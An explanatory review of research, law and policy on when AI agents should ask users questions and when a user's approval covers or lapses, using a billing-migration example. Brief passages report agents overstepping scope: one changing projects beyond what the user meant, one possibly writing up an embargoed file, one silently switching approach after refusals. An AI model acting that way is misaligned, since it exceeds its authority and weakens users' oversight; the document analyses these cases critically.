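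The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could see, copy or run, such as an error log or a Python version. Those they couldn't answer were about the software's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run. The billing agent would do better to ask "Are these two accounts the same customer?" than "What is your policy on duplicates?", because the manager may know the customer without ever having had a policy.

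The researchers also estimated which kinds of missing information were most closely linked to failure. Error details had the strongest link, followed by guidance on how to make the fix, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They argue that the information users most often leave out is not the most important, but their evidence is inconsistent. Their table lists error details as missing from 65% of incomplete reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their text reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most frequently missing information is also the most important.

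CLARITI is a small model trained to ask questions that were answerable and likely to matter. For 250 shortened reports, a coding agent received answers to one model's questions before it began work.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

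CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three tasks, so the more reliable result is that it did about as well with 41% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability from its training, its success rate fell to 24.4%. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else about the questions must also have gotten worse.

Even CLARITI's questions were answerable less than half the time. In the address example, a question with a 37% chance of a usable answer would be worth about nine minutes instead of 24, still more than the five minutes it takes to ask. Below a 21% chance, it wouldn't be worth asking.

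Real users might do better than these figures suggest, because they may know things they left out of the original report or be able to run a command to find out. The questions were also asked before any work began. An agent that has already examined the code or the customer table can show the user what it found, which may make its questions easier to answer.

### How the value changes during the work

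An answer that arrives late may be worth less, because the agent has already done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with the committed share $C(t)$, the fraction of the actions taken by time $t$ that depended on the missing information. They propose the bound

$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big) ,$$

on the grounds that the agent cannot undo those actions.

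In the address example, an immediate answer is worth 24 minutes. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on its choice of column, an answer is now worth at most 12. With an asking cost of five minutes, a question can be worthwhile only if

$$24\,(1 - C) > 5, \qquad \text{so } C < \tfrac{19}{24} \approx 0.79 .$$

The formula describes a real tendency, but it isn't a reliable bound because $C$ counts only the actions taken so far. If the first action depends on the missing information, $C$ is immediately 1 and the bound on the answer's value is zero, even if 99 dependent actions remain. If the next nine actions don't depend on that information, $C$ drops to 0.1 and the bound rises almost to the answer's full value again.

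It also assumes that every action takes the same effort and is equally hard to undo. Replacing one address column with the other in an import file might take a minute, even if building the file took many actions.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out harm from steps the agent has not yet taken. Suppose a wrong address would take 60 minutes to fix, with ten spent rebuilding the import file and 50 dealing with bills that the new system sends as soon as the import finishes. The agent is about to start the import, and 18 of its 20 actions so far have depended on the address. The committed share is 0.9, so an answer is worth at most 2.4 minutes under the formula. But an answer could still prevent the 50 minutes of work on the bills, saving an expected $0.4 \times 50 = 20$ minutes.

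A better rule subtracts only the losses that the agent can no longer avoid. If $p$ is the chance that the agent is wrong, $L$ the total loss from being wrong, $S(t)$ the part of that loss already beyond recovery, and $c$ the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$p\,\big(L - S(t)\big) > c .$$

By this rule, a question can be well worth asking just before an irreversible action, even at the very end of a job. (An agent owes the user some questions whatever their expected value.)

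### Supplying the answer at chosen moments

Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of timing by giving agents missing information at set points during a task. They used 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, the benchmark that deletes details from requests. Each agent worked under seven conditions: with full instructions, with the details never supplied, and with the details supplied 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The percentages refer to the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. The details arrived in an ordinary message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", and the agents could not ask questions.

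GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 ran only on MCP-Atlas. With three trials per condition, there were 6,048 runs in total. The table gives pass@3 and the number of task-and-model pairs behind each set of timed results.

| Missing information | Full instructions | No answer | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
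| *MCP-Atlas* | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 80% | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 18 |
| Constraint | 12% | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 23 |
| Input | 57% | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 28 |
| Context | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 5 |
| *TheAgentCompany* | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 20% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 65 |
| Constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15 |
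| Input | 29% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 50 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro* | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 83% | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 21 |
| Constraint | 81% | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 31 |
| Input | 83% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 24 |
| Context | 67% | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 12 |

Timing most clearly affected tasks with missing goals in MCP-Atlas. An answer 10% of the way through nearly restored full performance, while an answer at 70% made no difference. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet-ready data but had not specified CSV, and the models defaulted to JSON. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

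Converting a finished JSON file to CSV is usually quick. So some of the loss at 90% may have come from agents that didn't go back and use the answer, rather than from work they couldn't undo.

Answers about missing inputs, such as which file to use, lost their value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues say that on MCP-Atlas these answers stayed useful until about halfway through a run, but the success rate at that point was 36% with an answer and 33% without one, a difference of about one pair in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about an input still helped 90% of the way through.

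Clarification can still help when it comes late in a task. For constraints on SWE-Bench Pro, success was 68% when the answer came at the 90% point and 56% when it never came. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. Of the 22 results for answers at 70% or 90%, 12 were above the result with no answer, six were below it and four were equal. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that putting off any kind of clarification past the middle of the task makes performance worse than never asking. The benefit of late constraints is acknowledged in the body of the paper.

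In Howard's theory, free information can't make a perfect decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore it. Agents may still do worse, for example by introducing errors as they rework a finished report. The six lower results could be due to this or to chance.

The samples are small. The goal results on MCP-Atlas come from 18 pairs, so the drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five pairs. Several pairs share a task, so they aren't independent. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents with missing context did better than agents with full instructions, which is probably noise. The researchers found a statistically significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence made the task fail, and only up to the 30% point.

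The message itself may also have helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents missing an input scored 100% when they got the answer 10% of the way through the task, while agents given full instructions at the start scored 83%. Gulati and colleagues point out that a short reminder may be more noticeable than the same fact in a long request. They did not compare the answer with a message that contained nothing new.

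The study also doesn't measure the committed share, so it can't test the bound. Gulati and colleagues argue that early actions usually depend on the goal, while fewer depend on a particular input. That fits the results from MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro the results for goals and inputs were similar. Late answers may have remained useful there because a coding agent can often revise its repair near the end.

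One paper reports that models' results across tasks and timings were correlated, but this is weak evidence for its claim that timing effects come from the tasks rather than the models. Two models that do well on the same tasks will show such a correlation even if timing has no effect. The correlations were strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made little difference.

### When models asked

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 per model, in which agents could decide when to ask. The sessions used seven tasks from TheAgentCompany.

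| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not given |

The instructions partly prompted these questions by warning that the task might be missing critical information and telling the agent to ask for any missing details. That makes it more striking that Gemini asked none, and the other two models might have asked even fewer without the warning.

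GPT-5.2 asked nothing in almost half of these sessions, although every task was missing something, yet the researchers call it an over-clarifier. They also conclude that no model asked at the best time. For goals, they based that time on results pooled across the three benchmarks, and the strongest evidence for early answers comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany itself, success was 11% when the missing goal was supplied at the 10% point and 12% when it was never supplied. Models often asked late or not at all, but the sessions don't show that earlier questions would have helped on those tasks. The models are also about a year old.

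### When a mistake can't be repaired

A failed benchmark task does little harm, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent for which any single mistake might be irreparable. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. An action's payoff $\mu_t$ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of getting through every round is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

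Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, whose choice in situation $x$ is $\pi^m(x)$. The agent's regret is the difference between their chances of avoiding catastrophe:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t) .$$

Rare questions are provably not enough in general. If the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them.

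They then prove that an agent can do far better under certain assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Learnable mentor | The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless |
| Local generalisation | An action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation |
| Available mentor | The mentor answers every question before the agent has to act |

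The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Under these assumptions, an algorithm exists that makes both the regret and the fraction of rounds with a question go to zero. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, asks occasionally at random, and asks whenever its situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. The result guarantees only that the agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, so the mentor needs to be safe too.

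Gulati and colleagues cite this work as proof that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, which matches its first result but leaves out its second.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If a situation takes $n$ numbers to describe, the bound on questions over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds would be about 100,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 720,000 when $n = 10$. Describing a situation in an office job would take far more than ten numbers.

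*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world where its actions permanently affect what it can do later. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare.

In both papers, whether the agent asks depends largely on how unfamiliar its current situation is, regardless of how much work it has done. An agent that is 95% finished should still ask before an import unlike any it has seen the manager approve. But two imports that differ by a single ticked box can look almost identical, even though one emails 2,000 customers and the other emails nobody. The agent will ask about the one that sends emails only if its measure of similarity gives that box a lot of weight, which is hard to arrange for a setting nobody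 has thought of.

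## What the user's approval covers and when it lapses

On Thursday morning, the billing agent has no more questions about what the import will do. It still has to hold the import until the office manager agrees, because it has no right to email 2,000 customers on the firm's behalf without approval.

### Permission, authority and consent

The agent's login lets it run the import, including the emails. This is technical permission, which covers whatever the harness and credentials allow. Authority is the right to act on someone's behalf, which comes from what that person has said and done. Consent is a person's actual agreement to an act or outcome, and the scope of approval is the actions and outcomes that the user's consent covers.

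An agent can have permission, authority or specific consent without having the others. A login that can end the accounts team's export job gives the agent permission to end it, but not authority. If the manager asks the agent to read last year's invoices and the server rejects its password, it has authority but not permission. It can also have authority without specific consent, for instance to create a temporary file the manager never thought about.

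*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) argues that resource permissions show who can decide an outcome, but are not evidence that the people affected agreed to it. A lack of complaints isn't evidence of agreement either, since people may stay quiet because objecting is difficult or risky. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds that employees often refrain from things their access would allow, because of professional norms or fear for their jobs. Software has no direct equivalent of these restraints, so a firm that gives an agent an employee's login gives it the employee's access without the restraints.

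Users can't authorise an agent to do something they have no right to do themselves. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that people should be able to let software operate their online accounts, but only with privileges they already have and only until they withdraw permission. For example, a manager who isn't allowed to change another department's records can't authorise an agent to change them.

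### Asking for a decision

A question about the two address columns is worth asking if the answer might change what the agent does, but that reasoning works badly for approvals. Suppose the agent could sort out the doubtful accounts by reading the manager's private mailbox, which its login happens to reach. It is 98% sure that the manager wouldn't mind, and it expects to spend 30 minutes explaining itself if it is wrong. Asking would save an expected $0.02 \times 30 = 0.6$ minutes and take five, so by this reasoning the agent should read the mail without asking. Most people would say it should ask, because the mailbox belongs to the manager.

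Adding a large penalty for acting without permission could repair the calculation, but the penalty would then determine the result, and the agent would have to recognise that it needs permission before it could include the penalty.

One of the address columns was already the right one, so the manager's answer tells the agent which, and the agent might have learned that from an old bill. Permission to read the mailbox doesn't exist until the manager says yes, so the agent could not have found it in the files.

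Any knowledgeable colleague can answer a question of fact, but only someone with the power to decide can give approval. The request also has to describe what the person is agreeing to. A manager who is thinking about customer records would probably say yes quickly to "OK to run the import?" To get the decision it needs, the agent has to include the consequences: "The import will email all 2,000 customers, and we can't recall the emails. Shall I go ahead?"

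### What a representative may do without asking

US agency law covers people who act for someone else, called the principal. The law calls these people agents, but they are called "representatives" here to avoid confusion with AI agents. Agency law doesn't apply directly to software, but it addresses the same problem of incomplete instructions. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) points out that US rules on electronic transactions can bind a person to contracts their software makes without their knowledge.

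The standard summary of this law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), allows a representative to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

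Open Casebook adapts a case from the Restatement that makes the boundary easier to see. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, so Adam may sign a contract to buy them. But the seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, and has added a clause requiring arbitration of any claims over the bullying Paul suffered there. Adam has no authority to sign that contract, because no reasonable person would think a request to buy books covered it.

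In one real case of this kind, a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney lacked authority to sign it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes another case, in which roofers working for homeowners bought and opened shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The court held that the homeowners were bound by those terms because authority to buy the shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale.

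The import also combines two actions, transferring the records and emailing customers. If the manager has changed billing systems before and knows that they all send a welcome message, the emails may be incidental to the import, like the terms on the shingles. If the manager has never changed systems, a request to move records implies nothing about emailing customers.

The law judges a representative's understanding when they act, so an approval given on Tuesday may no longer hold on Friday. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), authority ends, even if nobody withdraws it, when circumstances should lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Suppose the manager told the agent to switch off the old system once the last record had moved to the new one. On Friday the last record arrives, but the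 new system's payment page is down. The agent has met the condition in its instructions, but it should still leave the old system on.

Under Section 8.11, representatives must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want or that are material to the representative's duties, unless doing so would breach a higher duty to someone else. This applies even when the representative needs no approval. The billing agent may merge the obvious duplicates without approval, but it should tell the manager which ones it merged.

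A separate rule, section 8.06, covers consent to acts that would otherwise be disloyal, such as competing with the principal. The consent counts only if the representative has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or has indicated that they don't want to. It must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The billing agent has no conflict of interest, but the rule is a good guide to what a fair request contains. It also suggests that "do whatever it takes" protects an agent less than it seems to.

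### When the surgeon finds something else

Surgeons sometimes discover a problem mid-operation, when the patient who could approve a change of plan is unconscious. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it in worse condition than the right, which was less diseased than he had expected. Her family doctor, who was there at her request, agreed with the diagnosis. The surgeon then operated on the left ear instead. She sued, claiming the operation had damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50.

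Brown accepted that the surgeon had operated skilfully, but held that a patient authorises an operation "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". A successful operation could not make up for missing consent, although its benefit and the surgeon's good faith could reduce the damages. The family doctor's silence didn't clearly help the surgeon either, because the patient had asked the doctor along to calm her nerves and nothing showed that she had authorised the doctor to agree to a different operation. The court left a jury to decide whether she had consented and whether there had been an emergency. It upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had found the damages excessive.

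The opinion allows a surgeon to go beyond what the patient approved when an injured, unconscious person needs prompt care, or when the surgeon finds an unexpected condition during an agreed operation that would endanger the patient's life or health if left alone. On the evidence, the left ear did not clearly fit either situation. The patient had noticed no particular trouble with it, and the surgeon found the disease through a separate examination.

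Half a century later, the Supreme Court of North Carolina gave surgeons more discretion. In *Kennedy v. Parrott*, Chief Justice Barnhill (1956) considered a surgeon who, while removing a patient's appendix, found enlarged cysts on her ovaries and punctured them. The patient later developed phlebitis, an inflammation of a vein, in her leg. She argued that she had never authorised the puncturing of the cysts, but she lost the case.

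Barnhill reasoned that the strict rule dated from a time when patients were awake during surgery and could answer. Under anaesthetic they can't, and a surgeon often completes the diagnosis only after making the incision. Consent to a major internal operation is therefore general unless there is evidence to the contrary. The surgeon may treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgement requires it. This permission applies only when the patient can't consent at the time and nobody with authority to consent is immediately available.

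That condition removes most of the support the case might give an AI agent. The surgeon would have had to close the incision and perhaps operate again later, while the billing agent only has to wait about two hours for a reply. Even at night, waiting until morning usually only delays the work. But if the agent finds at 2 a.m. that a full disk is corrupting customer records, it can pause the job that is filling the disk, provided the job is its own, and tell the manager what it did.

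As with a surgeon's incision, the area where an agent is already working also helps show what the user's approval covers. An agent that is converting the customer table can reasonably repair a broken date column in the same table. It shouldn't redesign the firm's invoices because it noticed a mistake in them while doing that work.

### New findings and exact amounts

Medical research can last for years, with participants who are awake and free to leave. Section 46.116 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires consent forms, where appropriate, to promise that researchers will tell participants about significant new findings that may relate to their willingness to continue.

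*New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), from a committee that advises the US health department on protecting research participants, considers what researchers should do when such a finding arises. It distinguishes re-consent, which means repeating the whole consent process with a participant, from only giving the participant new information. Some changes need neither. The paper's examples suggest three levels of response that an agent could use too.

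| Response | In a research study | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The upper age limit for new participants rises from 60 to 70 | The agent converts the records in a different order |
| Tell the person | Participants will have to make more visits for low-risk measurements | The move will finish on Friday afternoon instead of Friday morning |
| Ask again | The treatment has a significant new risk | The import will email every customer |

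The committee favours the least burdensome method that fits the case. Researchers might telephone participants about an urgent risk but wait until the next visit to mention a minor change. International ethics guidelines that SACHRP quotes leave less to judgement. They require researchers to renew consent after any substantive change in a study's procedures, or when new information could affect people's willingness to continue.

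SACHRP also notes that participants who keep attending after they receive new information may thereby show that they still consent. An agent should be careful about applying this idea to a manager who hasn't replied to a message. Unlike a participant who turns up for an appointment, the manager hasn't done anything that could show consent, and may not have read the message.

European payment law leaves much less to judgement. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a customer who authenticates an online payment must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. A computer can enforce this rule without understanding the purchase, but the rule protects only the amount and the payee, so the code remains valid if a shop substitutes a cheaper product at the same price.

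### Testing for a material change

A material change is a discovery that could reasonably have led the user to refuse or alter the approval. Because materiality depends on the user's decision, an agent can't judge it by the size of the event alone. The rules from law, medicine and payments suggest five things to check, though each can mislead.

| Test | Applied to the emails | A case it gets wrong |
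|---|---|---|
| Purpose: does the action serve the goal the user approved? | Flags them, because moving the records doesn't require them | Passes the operation on the left ear, which served the patient's general aim of treating her ears |
| Cost: does it take much more money or time than expected? | Passes them, unless the agent counts the time spent answering replies | Flags a rise in computing charges from $2 to $4 |
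| People affected: how many people does it touch? | Flags them, because they reach 2,000 customers | Flags putting all 2,000 postcodes into the format the new system needs |
| Data disclosed: does anyone receive new information? | Passes them, if each customer sees only details they already know | Flags telling the supplier's help desk which version of the old database the firm uses |
| Reversibility: can the agent fully undo it? | Flags them, because the firm can't recall an email | Passes a change in payment terms from 30 days to 14, which the agent could reverse before any bills go out |

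The checks on purpose, people and reversibility flag the emails, but those on cost and data may not, so an agent should run all five. A flag is a reason to think about the user's decision, but it doesn't always mean the agent must ask.

Some discoveries pass every test and are still material. Suppose the agent reads that the new system's supplier will close next year. The import still serves the same purpose, costs the same, affects the same people, discloses nothing new and is no harder to reverse, but the manager would probably want to call it off. The tests miss this because they apply only to the agent's action, and the discovery removes the reason for that action.

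"Could reasonably" is also a lower bar than "probably would". If three in ten managers would have refused the emails, the discovery is material even though the agent thinks this manager would probably agree.

Small changes can add up. Suppose the agent makes 20 minor departures from the plan, and each has an independent 5% chance of being one the manager would have objected to. The chance that at least one of them is unwelcome is

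$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

Each of the 20 may be too minor to justify an interruption, but the agent could list them all in one message before the import. It should also compare its current plan with the one the manager approved. If it only compares each step with the last, it may never notice how much the plan has changed.

### Relying on what the user would have said

An agent has to guess what the user would agree to, or it would stop at every step the user hadn't listed. The law allows such guesses for incidental acts such as buying petrol. Guessing also saves the user's attention for the decisions that need it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking for explicit consent at every decision is likely to fail, as it did with cookie banners, which people learned to dismiss.

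Acting on predicted consent can also respect the user's wishes better than following the request literally. The manager who told the agent to switch off the old system would be furious if it did so while customers couldn't pay. The agent can recognize that the approval has lapsed only by guessing what the manager would want.

But the agent's guess is least reliable where approval matters most. If the manager wrote the request without thinking of emails, just as the engineer never thought of lava, the agent can't tell from the request whether the manager would object to them. The agent can learn from past approvals, but these mostly cover familiar actions, which are less likely to need new approval.

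A reasonable person's preferences may also differ from this person's. Many patients would want a surgeon to treat the worse ear, but one who has had no trouble with that ear might prefer to leave it alone, and is entitled to. Similarly, the office manager might have promised customers last week that the firm would send them fewer emails.

The agent is also a poor judge of whether the user's approval still applies, because an agent trained to finish tasks may be too quick to conclude that the user would want it to finish this one. GPT-5.4 may have made this mistake when it wrote up the embargoed file.

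These objections are strongest when the user is easy to reach. If the agent is right about the manager's wishes, asking costs a few minutes, and if it is wrong, asking prevents the harm. So for a material change, the agent should normally use its guess only to decide what to do while it waits. It can act on the guess itself when nobody with authority is available and delay would do serious harm, as long as it does no more than necessary and reports it. The user can always widen the scope, for example by telling the agent that it may send routine notices without asking. (Even then, the manager is not consenting for the 2,000 customers.)

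### What developers publish

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, leaves much of this to the model's judgement. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company explains that Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Under the constitution, Claude should also stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting idly, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or keeping its choices reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

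OpenAI puts more weight on agreement beforehand. Under its 2025 Model Spec, an agent should work within an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects and expenses are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. This works well for foreseeable matters, but when a side effect is one that nobody foresaw, the agent has to rely on general care.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). If the billing agent could meet Friday's deadline only by borrowing a colleague's login, it should miss the deadline. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development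 from 2027.

Under all three documents, the billing agent should hold the import and ask. Anthropic similarly tells Claude that it may say it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than subverting a safeguard. But abandoning a task midway can also do harm. If the agent asks about the emails before it imports the first record, the manager can still cancel without consequences. If it stops after 900 records, the firm's customers are split between two systems, and 900 of them have already received an email about the move.

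These rules describe what developers want, but the AgentAbstain results suggest that a written rule alone doesn't give a model the judgement to apply it.

### Approvals that expire

Software could also enforce the limits of an approval. Jenkins and colleagues report on a three-day workshop in March 2026, where 30 experts discussed the security and privacy of AI agents. They concluded that consent mechanisms built around a single decision are poorly suited to multi-step work. In their example, an agent gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to make a booking. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first still has the address.

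The workshop experts suggest, among other things, asking the user only when the agent departs from its expected path, requiring authentication for highly sensitive decisions, and placing fixed gates before certain actions. They don't say how large a departure should trigger a question. They also warn that if a user withdraws consent midway, other agents working on the task may not find out. Agency law has a similar weakness, because a revocation takes effect only when the representative has notice of it. The suggestions are expert opinions that the workshop didn't test.

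Shajari proposes attaching a version number to an agent's authority. When something changes, the system checks whether the change could affect what the agent may do. If the check shows that the agent's authority has changed, the system raises the version number and stops accepting approvals that carry the old one. For example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Market conditions then move outside those in which the agent was tested, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it and requires a new authorisation.

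In this example, nobody has edited a policy or changed the agent. The tests of the agent are still valid, but they no longer apply to the market it is trading in. Shajari also allows a separate version number for the conditions behind a particular action, so an approval can lapse even if the agent's general authority stays the same.

A prototype rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests covered only trading, and the method works only if the system detects the relevant change.

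For the billing job, the manager's approval could be tied to the import tool's settings, as a payment code is tied to an amount. If someone later turned the emails on, the approval would no longer be valid. But somebody has to choose which settings to include. If the emails were already on and nobody had checked, the approval would still be valid and the emails would go out.

Including every setting creates the opposite problem. Suppose an approval depends on 30 settings, each with an independent 2% chance of changing harmlessly before the import. The approval survives with probability

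$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55 ,$$

so the manager would have to approve the same import again almost half the time. A check like Shajari's would help if it could recognise the harmless changes, but that again requires a judgement about what matters to the manager.

Kadaboina deals with a related case, in which an agent accepts another service's terms on a person's behalf. The agent has to consent again if the terms change, if it starts acting for a different person, or if its own model, tools or reasoning settings change. For example, if the firm upgrades the agent's model on Wednesday night, the new model has to reassess the terms before acting on Thursday, because the old model assessed them on Tuesday.

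The proposal also tries to record more than a click. In an earlier terms-of-service system that Kadaboina built for human users, the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. The new design requires an agent to record its understanding of every clause, and its reasoning before each action. Kadaboina checked the logic of the process with a formal model of limited size and built a demonstration with two agents. Neither the model nor the demonstration shows that an agent's record of its understanding is accurate.

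Under this design, an agent can also accept some clauses and dispute others, and the service then blocks only the functions that the disputed clauses govern. The office manager could similarly approve the transfer but refuse the emails. The agent would then look for a way to import the records without sending the emails, and hold the import if it couldn't find one.

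## How people approve and supervise running agents

The office manager can consent to the emails only if the agent's request mentions them. Coding agents often just show a command and ask whether they may run it, which makes the user's approval much less meaningful. Surveys, usage data and a few public accidents suggest that users often click to approve without giving informed consent.

### What people do with a permission request

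For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour, so the figures may make that behaviour look better than it is.

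Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. But 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look more closely at unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

Two-thirds are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. This is sensible, but it can go wrong when the agent discovers something partway through the task. If the billing agent asks to read last night's backup, the request may look unrelated to moving the live records unless the agent explains that an export job is holding the database.

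People scrutinize agents less as time passes, as they come to trust them, and when they are tired or rushed. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% watch an agent less once it has proved reliable. When agents display their reasoning, 42.1% sometimes skip it because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much of it. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

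Most people (70.1%) reported paying more attention when the work is important or risky, but they judge the risk partly from what they know at the start. The manager might reasonably treat Tuesday's request as routine and stop watching, but the import only becomes risky on Thursday, when the agent finds the email setting.

Users can also approve more than they mean to. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed.

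Refusals can be just as unclear. Another interviewee turned down several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the manager refuses the import, for example, the agent needs to know whether the objection is to the emails or to moving the records that day.

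### How often agents ask and people interrupt

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often people interrupted Claude Code with how often it paused to ask for clarification, across 500,000 interactive sessions. The agent paused more often than people interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks got harder, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

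Interruptions also increased with the user's experience, as did automatic approval, where the user lets every action run without a prompt.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 past sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 past sessions) |
| Stretches of work the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 past sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users also started with a default setting that required them to approve each action, so they had less reason to interrupt. The study breaks down the agent's questions by difficulty but not by experience, so it doesn't show whether agents ask experienced users less.

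Few of these stops were about consent. When the agent paused, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval or confirmation in only 11%. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%), because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because requirements had changed (5%). Claude classified the reasons itself, and the study didn't check whether it paused at the right moments. The experiments on question timing give some reason to doubt that it did.

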